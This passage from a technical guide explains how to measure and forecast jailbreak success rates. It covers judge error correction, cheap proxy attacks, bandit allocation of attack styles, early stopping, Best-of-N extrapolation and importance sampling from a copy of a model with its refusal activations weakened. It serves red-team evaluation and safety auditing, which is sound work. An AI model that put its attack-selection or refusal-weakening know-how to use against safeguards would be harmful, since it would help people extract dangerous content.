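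measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

and solving for the true rate gives

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the error rates from *ATTCK-R*, the formula changes a measured rate of 50% to 53% and the company's 2% to −10%, which is impossible. At those error rates, the judge would have flagged more than 9% of the company's responses even if all of them were harmless. The formula is reliable only to the extent that the responses used to measure the judge's errors resemble those in the audit.

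For the same reason, Chouldechova and colleagues want auditors to report a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. They cite a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, it succeeded on 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet, which reversed which model appeared more vulnerable.

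The company's 70% figure applies only to random rewordings of its requests. When the company runs templates and iterative refinement on the remaining 140 requests, the responses will look different, so the specialists will have to read a new sample from each attack.

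## Getting an answer from fewer runs

The company's audit took 20,000 attempts, and the next version of its assistant will need an audit too. The company may not need to repeat the full audit if a quicker test predicts the result, if it directs most attempts where they are likely to succeed, or if the answer is clear halfway through. Each shortcut adds an error that the full audit doesn't have.

### Predicting the result from a quicker test

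In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer and colleagues ran one strong attack and three that need less compute on 33 open models with up to roughly 10 billion parameters. The strong attack combined six methods, including GCG, PAIR and a collection of handwritten templates. It sent 727 different inputs for each of 300 requests, or over 7 million attempts across the models. The attack counted as successful on a request if any input drew a response that two separate classifiers both flagged.

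Direct prompting, the simplest of the three low-compute attacks, sends the plain request once. Prefilling sends the same request and supplies the first few words of the model's reply. An embedding-space attack changes the lists of numbers that the model converts tokens into. It is much faster than GCG because it adjusts numbers gradually instead of swapping whole tokens. However, it requires white-box access, and nobody could type the resulting input into a chat window.

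The strong attack took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one graphics processor. Direct prompting and prefilling took one second, and the embedding-space attack took about five. At those rates, a list of 200 requests would take about four days with the strong attack and under 20 minutes with any of the others.

Across model families, direct prompting ranked the models in nearly the same order as the strong attack. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two proxies. Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models the two tests put in the same order, was 0.83 for direct prompting. If no models tie, the tests disagree on (1 − 0.83)/2 of the pairs, or about one in 12. Many of the pairs were easy to order because the models ranged from very weak ones to ones trained specifically to resist attacks, so an auditor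 comparing two similar models should expect more mistakes.

A ranking doesn't give the auditor a success rate. Suppose three versions of a model answer 1%, 2% and 4% of plain requests. The strong attack might succeed on 10%, 20% and 30% of requests, or on 60%, 90% and 99%. The rank correlation is perfect in both cases, but a company with a limit of 25% could release two of the versions in the first case and none in the second.

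Beyer and colleagues also report a linear correlation of 0.87, which measures how well a straight line predicts the strong attack's success rate from the proxy's. Their summary attributes the two headline correlations jointly to direct prompting and the embedding-space attack, but the 0.87 must belong to the embedding-space attack, because they describe direct prompting's linear fit as poor. Direct prompting generally succeeded on less than 5% of requests, except on models that the strong attack broke almost every time. Its success rate therefore varied by only a few percentage points across nearly the whole range of robustness.

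That squeeze is also why direct prompting needs at least 50 requests to rank models better than the other two methods. A model that answers 2% of plain requests has a 36% chance of answering none out of 50, which would make it look as safe as a model that never answers. With 300 requests, the chance is 0.2%. The researchers expect direct prompting to need more requests as models improve. At the 0.6% success rate that Hughes and colleagues measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 200 requests would produce no successes about 30% of the time.

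Filters are also a problem, because one that catches plainly worded requests could reduce the direct rate to zero and still let reworded requests through. Beyer and colleagues tested models without filters and want further tests on larger models and with other attacks before anyone relies on the result more widely.

The proxy is most useful for choosing which version to audit. The researchers applied it to copies of Llama 3 8B taken at different points in its safety training, and direct prompting again ordered them better than the other proxies. If the company had five candidate versions, auditing them all would take 100,000 attempts. It could instead send each plain request ten times to every version (10,000 attempts), then run the full audit only on the version that ranks best (20,000 attempts). Repeating the requests is an untested variation on the proxy, but sending each one once might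 produce too few successes to compare. If the ranking is wrong, the company could pick the second-best version, but the full audit would still measure the rate of the version it picked.

The company shouldn't also train the model to lower the proxy's rate. Training on plain requests teaches the model to refuse them, and the proxy may then no longer predict how the model responds to other requests.

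### Moving attempts to the attacks that work

In the company's audit, 14,000 of the 20,000 attempts went to the 140 requests that never succeeded. An auditor can avoid some of these attempts by using early results to decide where later ones go. Statisticians call this kind of decision a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler deciding how often to play each of several slot machines with unknown payouts. In an audit, the machines are attacks or requests, and a payout is a successful attempt.

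Suppose templates have succeeded in six of ten attempts so far, and rewriting by an attacker model has succeeded in one of two. The simplest rule, called ε-greedy, usually picks the attack with the best record, in this case templates. With a small fixed probability ε, it picks an attack at random instead, so an unlucky start doesn't rule out an attack forever.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule gives a bonus to attacks with few attempts. For attack i, with nᵢ attempts out of n in total,

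score = (success rate so far) + c · √(ln n / nᵢ)

where c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, templates score 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and rewriting scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61. The auditor tries rewriting next, because two attempts are too few to judge it by. Its bonus shrinks each time.

Thompson sampling represents what the auditor knows about each attack's true success rate as a probability distribution. If every rate was equally likely at the start, s successes and f failures give the distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). The software draws one random value from each attack's distribution, runs the attack with the highest draw, and updates that attack's distribution with the result. Here it would compare a draw from Beta(7, 5) for templates with one from the much wider Beta(2, 2) for rewriting, and would choose rewriting about 38% of the time.

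*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules with a plain rotation through seven attacks on models that write code. Each test ran 200 conversations in rotation, then 200 under the rule. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rotation succeeded in 29.0% of conversations, ε-greedy in 57.0%, UCB in 65.5% and Thompson sampling in 70.5%. On two weaker targets, where rotation already succeeded about 80% of the time, the rules added only five to eight percentage points.

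The rules can also drop a good attack. Against Llama 3.1 8B, Thompson sampling used one of the seven attacks only twice in 200 conversations, although that attack had the highest success rate under rotation, with 27 successes out of 29. It never used two others. Horal and colleagues therefore chose UCB, which spread its attempts more evenly, to select attacks in the competition they were entering. UCB worked less well for choosing among harmful topics, because there were too many for the number of conversations and it kept sampling them almost equally.

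A selection rule adds less when all the options are already strong. Ziakas and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B with Red-Bandit, which chooses among ten styles of attack. With an ordinary attacker model, choosing styles by ε-greedy instead of at random raised the success rate of a single attempt from 38.5% to 50.9%. With attackers trained for each style, the same change raised it only from 55.8% to 58.7%. Exploring also uses up attempts. Against GPT-4o, Red-Bandit with UCB did worse than another attack when each request got one attempt (29.8% compared with 48.2%) but better when each got ten (93.3% compared with 82.4%). All of these success rates come from word matching, so the comparisons are more informative than the rates themselves.

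How often a selection rule chose each style is unreliable evidence of the target's weaknesses. On GPT-4o, ε-greedy used slang in 46% of its attempts, while UCB used it in 7% and favoured historical scenarios. A developer who saw only one of these records could spend weeks on the wrong problem. Trying every style equally often and comparing their success rates gives better evidence.

False alarms do more harm here than in an audit that gives every request the same number of attempts. If the judge keeps marking failed attempts at a request as successes, any of these rules will send that request more and more attempts. An auditor should therefore have a person check the first few reported successes before the rule acts on them.

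### Fifty trials out of 824

An auditor may care more about some failures than others. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) adds this preference to Thompson sampling. It uses 824 recorded trials in which a GPT-4o agent handled 70 airline customer-service scenarios. The tasks were ordinary and involved no attacker, so the failures were the agent's own mistakes.

They gave each scenario an impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an action that nobody can undo). At each step, their software drew a failure probability for every scenario, multiplied it by the impact score and ran the scenario with the highest product. A statistical model also predicted failures from features known in advance, such as whether the task involved a payment. Each prediction counted as much as two real trials and helped most at the start, when few scenarios had results.

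Each failure earned points according to its impact. With 50 trials, this method earned 86.1% of the points an oracle would have earned, compared with 24.9% for even allocation. The oracle is an imaginary auditor who also gets only 50 trials but knows every outcome beforehand, so it found 50 failures worth five points each, for a total of 250. The method's 215 points were about a fifth of the 1,057 points for all recorded failures, and repeated failures on one scenario counted each time. The method therefore found serious failures quickly, but 86.1% isn't the share of the agent's weaknesses that it found.

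Much of the gain came from using the impact scores. A simple ε-greedy rule that multiplied each scenario's impact by its failure rate so far reached 82.1%, while the same rule without the impact scores reached 66.5%. By 700 trials, all the adaptive methods had found over 99% of what the oracle could, while an even split of trials had found 81%.

The method benefited from frequent failures, which an auditor of a well-defended model won't see. Under even allocation, the agent failed in about 22 of the 50 trials. The company's attack succeeds once in 50 attempts, so a selection rule would have about one success to learn from after that many. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario as safe because the method gave it few trials.

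### Repairing the success rate

The published figures imply that the adaptive method produced about 44 failures in 50 trials, or 88%, while the agent's actual failure rate across the scenarios was a little over 40%. The method searched for failures, so its trials were not a representative sample. For the same reason, the 70.5% and 29.0% in the *RedTWIZ* test are results for one model facing the same seven attacks in different proportions.

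The company would have this problem if it used a selection rule on its 200 requests. Its judge flagged about 6.7% of attempts on the 60 vulnerable requests, so a rule that put 90% of the attempts there would produce a plain rate of 6% instead of 2%.

The auditor can correct this by giving less weight to results from requests that the rule favoured. If qₜ is the probability with which the rule picked the request it used at attempt t, and cₜ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, then over T attempts on a list of R requests

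estimated rate = (1/T) · Σₜ cₜ / (R · qₜ)

Each vulnerable request had a probability of 0.9/60 = 0.015, three times the 1/200 it would have had under even allocation, so each success on it counts as one third. That brings the 6% back to 2%. A success on one of the neglected requests would count as seven. (Importance sampling for rare outputs uses the same correction.)

Large weights make the estimate unstable. In a run of 2,000 attempts, one success on a neglected request would add 0.35 percentage points to the estimated rate. If the neglected requests had received 1% of the attempts instead of 10%, one success would add 3.5 points, more than the rate the company is trying to measure. The correction fails for any request that the rule could never have picked. UCB always picks the request with the highest score, so an auditor who wants to use the correction has to reserve a share of attempts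 for random choice and record the probability of picking each request.

Averaging each request's own success rate may be easier, but it is also slightly biased and tends to give too low a result. A request that fails its first few attempts by bad luck gets no more, so its rate stays too low, while one that succeeds early gets many more attempts, which correct any good luck.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) predict the result for every question from earlier models' answers, then use weighted results to correct the average prediction. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In their simulations, choosing questions evenly sometimes worked better than choosing them cleverly, and no selection rule was always best.

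Weighting corrects only the rate per attempt. ASR@100 depends on the results of 100 attempts at each request, and those results don't exist for a request that the selection rule dropped after three. The company should therefore divide attempts evenly across requests when measuring the rates it reports, and use a selection rule in a separate search for failures to fix.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

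A request counts as a success under ASR@100 after one real success, so the company could have stopped testing each request at that point without changing the result. If the flags were distributed as assumed earlier and came in random order, the first would have come after about 50 attempts on requests with one flag, 34 on those with two and 8 on those with about 12. The 60 requests would have taken about 1,600 attempts instead of 6,000, a saving of 22% on the whole audit.

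A person has to confirm each flag before the attempts stop, since about 30% of the company's flags are false. The company would also lose its simple count of successes per attempt. This saving is small for a well-defended model, because most attempts go to requests that never succeed.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate of the average success rate is precise enough. It works inside the institute's Inspect framework or on results an auditor has already collected. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, which is the range that contains the true rate with a given probability (97% by default) if the statistical model is right. The model estimates a success rate for every request, and for requests with few results it also uses results from the others. Testing stops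 when the interval is narrower than 5 percentage points or has almost stopped shrinking.

Pilditch tested this on nine combinations of task and score, each with about 2,000 planned trials. The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, or 59% to 84% where answers were either right or wrong. The average difference from the full result was 0.6 percentage points, and the largest was 2.2. Savings were greatest for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial. An auditor could use StrongREJECT's score this way, but would then be measuring the average score, not the success rate.

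The nine tests covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and the lowest success rate was about 5%. Audits often have to measure much lower rates, and the default width is too coarse for them. An interval from 0% to 4.9% would be narrow enough for optstop to stop, but it can't show whether a model meets a limit of 1%. At the company's rate of 2%, about 150 independent attempts, around three of them successful, would bring the width below 5 points. Bringing it below 1 point would take about 3,700 attempts.

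Pilditch included a safeguard for low rates. When the estimate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual width has to fall below 1 point. None of the nine tests triggered the safeguard. In a separate test on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, compared with 910 trials and an estimate of 0.8% with it.

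For that test, however, Pilditch raised the threshold for the safeguard from 1% to 10%. At the default 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% would have been above the threshold, so the safeguard might never have switched on. An auditor who expects a low rate should raise the threshold and choose a narrower width. The software also treats every request as having a success rate of at least 0.25%, so it can't support a claim that the average is lower.

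A successful attack must also be scored as 1, because optstop's safeguard applies only to low scores. Many safety tests score a refusal as 1 and a harmful answer as 0. On that scale, a model that fails 1% of the time scores 99%, so the safeguard doesn't apply.

The method also assumes that the order of results doesn't matter, which is true for random rewordings in new conversations. The assumption fails if an attack improves its input after every refusal, because later attempts are stronger than earlier ones. It also fails if a bandit rule picks requests by their results.

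### Checking the results as they come in

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for a single look at the data, after a number of attempts fixed in advance. If an auditor calculates one at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%, not 5%. An auditor who stops at the first result below the release limit is therefore more likely to pass a model whose true rate is above it.

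Pilditch uses Bayesian intervals because they don't depend on why the testing stopped. Their accuracy still depends on the statistical model used to compute them. In simulations for the optstop paper, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

Hsu and Shekhar use confidence sequences, which are intervals updated after each result. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true rate, so the auditor can check the interval after every attempt and stop once the answer is good enough.

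One way to build them uses an imaginary gambler for each possible success rate. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is wrong, at odds that would be fair if it were right. If the rate is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor can rule out the rate when the gambler does.

Suppose the company wants to show that its new version's rate per attempt is below 1%, making one attempt at a time on a randomly chosen request. A gambler who stakes everything on each attempt failing multiplies the money by 1/0.99 each time and reaches $20 after 299 failed attempts in a row. An auditor with a plan fixed in advance would need the same number, but a single success would bankrupt the gambler. A gambler who stakes half the money each time needs 595 failed attempts, but each success only halves the money and adds about 138 attempts, so the company can still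 reach its conclusion after a success or two. If the true rate is close to 1%, the test may run for a very long time.

The betting method can be combined with uneven selection of requests. But when some requests have a very small chance of selection, one success on them carries so much weight that the gambler has to bet less, and smaller bets take longer to rule anything out. Hsu and Shekhar found that the betting method with equal chances of selection was competitive in all the situations they simulated.

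### Shortening the list of requests

Benchmark compression removes most of the requests from the list, while the methods so far keep the full list available. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on the subject in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and cited several widely used tests for which fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those from the full set.

A common method starts with a table of how earlier models did on every question. It groups questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the group's size. Building the table takes many full evaluations, so the method saves money only if the auditor reuses the selected questions often or can get the results from someone else. Methods that use only the text of the questions don't need the table, but questions that look different may still test the same ability.

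Ling and colleagues conclude that no reduction is safe for every benchmark. A shortened list may keep the overall ranking but reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Lists built from earlier models' results may fail on models that are much better or of a different type, where choosing questions at random can do about as well. Some methods remove questions that are too easy or badly written and report the score on the rest. That may be a better test, but its score doesn't estimate the original one.

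Sets of harmful requests are hard to compress. If every earlier model refused a request, it doesn't distinguish those models, so a method that keeps the most informative questions may drop it, even though the next model could fail on it. Random selection has a similar weakness when failures are rare. If the company randomly cut its list from 200 requests to 40, any particular request would have an 80% chance of being left out. The margin on its ASR@100 of 30% would also grow from about ±6 percentage points to about ±14.

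The company could use a short list of requests for quick checks while it is still changing the assistant, but should keep all 200 for the release decision. If it has to cut attempts from that final audit, it would do better to stop testing each request after a confirmed success than to drop requests.

| Method | Access needed | Saving | What it estimates | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
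| Direct prompting | Black-box | About 1,700-fold in processor time | The order of models by robustness | Models are similar, plain requests almost never succeed, or a filter catches plain wording |
| Embedding-space attack | White-box | About 350-fold in processor time | The order of models and, roughly, the success rate | The model or the attack differs from those in the original comparison |
| Bandit allocation | Black-box, with a judge working during the run | About 3.5 times as many weighted failures in 50 trials | Where failures are; the rate per attempt only after weighting | Successes are rare, the judge gives false alarms, or a good attack starts badly |
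| Stopping each request at its first confirmed success | Black-box, with a person checking flags during the run | 22% of attempts in the invented audit | ASR@N | The checker confirms a false alarm |
| optstop | Black-box, with requests in random order | 57% to 97% of trials on capability and writing tests | The average success rate per attempt, or the average score | The rate is near or below 1%, refusals count as 1, or the attack adapts |
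| Confidence sequence | Black-box, with known selection probabilities | Large when the true rate is far from the limit, little or none when it is close | A range for the rate that stays valid at any stopping point | The list of requests doesn't represent what attackers want |
| Shortened request set | Black-box, often with earlier models' results | Over 80% of questions on some benchmarks | The score on the full set | The model is of a new kind, or failures are rare |

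## Estimating risk under many attempts and heavy use

The company in the invented audit made 100 attempts at each request. A fraudster with a script could make 10,000, and when the assistant is public, thousands of people may attack it at the same time. Repeating the audit with 10,000 attempts per request would take 2 million attempts, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast the result from a much smaller test.

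### Why a small test misses rare failures

Suppose an attack succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. In a test of 300 independent attempts, the auditor has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing no successes. If attackers then make a million attempts, the model will give them about 1,000 harmful answers.

A clean result does set an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

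p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 attempts produce no success, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million attempts without a success.

The limit is misleading when you pool requests chosen because they had no flags. The company's judge flagged none of the 14,000 attempts at 140 such requests, but the selection guaranteed that result, so it doesn't support a limit of 3/14,000, or about 0.02%. For any one of these requests, 100 failed attempts rule out only rates above about 3%.

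### One persistent attacker or many casual ones

When many people each try a different request once, the rate per attempt is enough to forecast the number of harmful answers. The company's rate is 1.4% after correcting for false alarms, so 1,000 such attacks a day would produce about 14 harmful answers.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that an attacker who keeps trying the same request is a different case. The attacker's chance of success depends on how easy that particular request is. The company's corrected ASR@100 is 26.5%, but it would have been 76% if every request had the same 1.4% success rate per attempt, so a forecast has to account for how much requests vary in difficulty.

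### From 100 attempts to 10,000

The method that Feng and colleagues propose, called SABER, gives each request its own success probability θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. All N attempts at that request fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging over the requests gives the share that still hold out after N attempts:

1 − ASR@N = E[(1 − θ)^N]

SABER then assumes that the values of θ follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1). When α is well below 1, most of the values lie close to zero, which describes a list with many requests that almost never succeed. Multiplying this density by (1 − θ)^N only raises the second exponent by N, so the average has an exact formula:

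1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

B is the constant that makes the area under a Beta curve equal 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For typical values of α and β, the approximation is good once N reaches about 20. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived the same law for repeated attempts at benchmark problems.

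The share of requests on which all N attempts fail therefore shrinks as a power of N, and a larger α makes it shrink faster. (One sentence in the SABER paper states the effect of α backwards.) The auditor estimates α and β by choosing the values that make the observed number of successes on each request most probable.

The auditor also knows ASR@n from the test itself. Dividing the formula for N attempts by the formula for n attempts removes the constant in front, which leaves the anchored version:

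ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

For the company, α is about 0.12. A Beta distribution with α = 0.12 and β = 8.5 has an average of 1.4% and gives an ASR@100 of about 27%, close to both corrected figures. The forecasts are

ASR@1,000 ≈ 1 − 0.735 · (100/1,000)^0.12 ≈ 44%

ASR@10,000 ≈ 1 − 0.735 · (100/10,000)^0.12 ≈ 58%

Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about 24% of the requests that are still holding out.

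The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. By this estimate, succeeding on half of the list would take about 2,500 attempts per request. Succeeding on 95% would take over 500 billion, or about 6 billion if α were 0.15. Extrapolations that large are too sensitive to α to be useful. On easier targets, where reaching 95% took only 223 to 484 attempts, Feng and colleagues predicted the number needed with errors of 4% to 19%, using 200 attempts per request.

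### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the anchored formula, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They used three attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the responses with two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 randomly chosen attempts per request.

The average error was 1.66 percentage points, which is the figure in the paper's abstract and the average of the 12 errors in its results table. The introduction incorrectly gives 1.25. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's true success rate equaled its observed rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It treated a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

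Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low. The worst was 82.5%, compared with a measured 88.6%. A developer using the method should therefore expect it to understate the risk more often than overstate it. The Beta assumption passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations.

The company's assistant is harder to break than anything in this experiment, where ASR@1,000 was at least 72% in every combination and the lowest fitted α was 0.15. The company's 44% estimate uses the same tenfold extrapolation that the researchers checked, but its 58% estimate is for 10,000 attempts, and the experiment stopped at 1,000.

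Small changes in α matter more the further the forecast goes. If α is plausibly between 0.09 and 0.15, the forecast ranges from 40% to 48% at 1,000 attempts and from 51% to 63% at 10,000. The confidence interval in the SABER paper covers only the uncertainty in α and omits the margin of about ±6 points on ASR@100 that comes from having just 200 requests.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same Beta model to jailbreak, mathematics and programming data before SABER. Until then, researchers usually plotted the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and extended a straight line. This often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the early part of the curve may not follow the power law that governs the later part. The Beta model's predictions came closest to the results of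 10,000 real attempts per problem.

They also used software to choose which request to try next. It always picks the request with the fewest successes so far, and breaks ties by picking the one with the fewest attempts. An easy request is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts whether its success rate is 25% or 75%, so measuring that rate precisely is of little use. This is nearly the opposite of a bandit rule, which keeps choosing options that have already succeeded.

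### What 100 attempts can't settle

These forecasts depend heavily on the Beta assumption. For the company, it implies that about 45% of the requests have a success rate below one in 10,000, and 100 attempts per request are too few to distinguish those requests from ones that never succeed.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this. With n attempts per request, the results determine the success rate for up to n attempts, but usually not for more, however many requests the auditor tests. This is because the success counts determine only the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, whereas ASR@N depends on the averages up to θ^N. Two lists of requests can therefore produce the same distribution of results in the test but very different success rates with more attempts.

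Their simplest bound needs no assumption about how θ varies:

(1 − ASR@n)^(N/n) ≤ 1 − ASR@N ≤ 1 − ASR@n

The company's ASR@100 of 26.5% is consistent with an ASR@1,000 anywhere from 26.5% to about 95%, before allowing for sampling error. The low end applies if requests that failed 100 times never succeed. The high end applies if every request has the same success rate of about 0.3% per attempt, which the company's uneven results already contradict. Using the full set of results would narrow the range.

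| Assumption about the company's requests | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have the same 1.4% rate | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.12 | 26.5% | 44% | 58% |
| Requests that resisted 100 attempts always will | 26.5% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| None (bounds only) | 26.5% | 26.5% to 95% | 26.5% to nearly 100% |

Singh and Singh calculated the narrower ranges for public data with 10,000 attempts at each problem. For Llama 3 8B on a set of mathematics problems, 16 attempts per problem would have left the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts anywhere from 0.1% to 16.8%. With 64 attempts the range shrank to between 6.6% and 6.8%, and the actual share was 6.7%. (These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems.)

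They also found a case where the Beta model failed badly. A larger language model solved 126 of 127 school mathematics problems more than 20% of the time, but solved the remaining one only 0.13% of the time. A Beta curve fitted to 64 attempts per problem predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even a low estimate of the true share was over 85 times higher. The error is tiny in percentage points, but on a list of harmful requests, a model could resist a much larger group of requests far better than the rest, and a single smooth curve could miss that group.

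Feng and colleagues allow for requests that can never succeed, for example because a filter always catches them. If these make up a share π of the list, the forecast becomes

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α))

and it levels off at 1 − π. Without that term, the model predicts that every target will eventually fail on every request.

The company could test its forecast by picking 20 requests at random from those without a confirmed success and making up to 900 more attempts at each, stopping when one succeeds. If the forecast is right, the attack has about a 24% chance of succeeding on each request, so it should succeed on about five. The chance of it failing on all 20 would be only 0.4%, so that result would be good evidence that many of these requests are close to impossible for this attack. The test would take up to 18,000 attempts, nearly as many as the original audit.

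This advice conflicts with a simulation by Feng and colleagues, in which a budget of 10,000 attempts gave the most precise estimate of α when split across 1,000 requests, with about ten attempts on each. But that simulation drew its success rates from a Beta distribution. An auditor who isn't sure of the distribution's shape gains more from extra attempts per request.

### Forecasting the most dangerous inputs

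A developer may also want to know how bad the worst input will be among the huge number that users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model's response to a given input shows a particular harmful behaviour. Even if these probabilities are all so low that the behaviour never appears in a small test, the highest of them indicate how high the probabilities will reach in a larger set of inputs.

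The method converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score above ψ:

log(share above ψ) = a · ψ + b

Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n inputs. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, justifies this extrapolation. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight in the upper tail.

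In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs shrinks the exponent of the worst input's success probability by a constant factor. Suppose the top 1% of inputs each have a success probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. Another tenfold increase brings it to about −2.7, so the worst of 10,000 inputs should succeed about 0.2% of the time. For the worst of 100,000 inputs, the forecast is about 1.7%.

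The researchers tested this forecasting method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological materials. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 inputs meant to draw out the answer from two Claude models and their base models. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs.

Forecasts from a line fitted to the top ten scores were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Of the line's forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten of the measured value. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A single forecast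 of this kind is therefore a weak basis for a release decision.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. This understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each input and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts for up to 10,000 inputs were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, though the probabilities in this test were much higher to begin with.

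Many weak inputs can be as dangerous as one strong one. The chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of n inputs once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues used a test of 1,000 inputs to forecast this chance for up to 500,000 inputs, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of inputs, but checking that would be far too expensive.

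### Measuring rare responses by importance sampling

These forecasts need elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one by ordinary sampling takes a great many responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that testing a single response per request can miss harmful behavior. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

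Some of that increase may come from the judge, a small trained version of StrongREJECT, because one false alarm in 10,000 responses is enough to count a request as broken. The sampling settings also differed between the two measurements.

To avoid sampling 10,000 responses every time, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces response x, let q(x) be the same for the altered copy, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

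P(harmful) = Σₓ p(x) · h(x) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered copy, with each harmful one weighted by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 responses and the altered copy gives one 20% of the time. In 500 responses, the original would probably give no harmful replies, while the copy would give about 100. If each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, the estimate is 100 · 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

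In practice, the weights vary from response to response, and the method works poorly if the copy behaves too differently from the original. If the original gives a harmful reply fairly often but the copy hardly ever does, that reply will usually be missing from the sample and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues create the copy by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. They keep it close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automatic search that uses a tenth of the requests.

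The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. There is no good way to check the estimates for much rarer replies, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain none.

An auditor needs the model's weights to build the altered copy, so an outsider can't do this with a model behind a website. The company that developed the model can, and it can include its output filter by counting a response as harmful only if the filter lets it through. Methods for outsiders are also appearing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often ordinary prompts cause extreme use of computing resources, and tests its method on ten open models and two leading commercial ones. It also notes that OpenAI's simulation of real use becomes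 imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Where real attacks depart from the forecast

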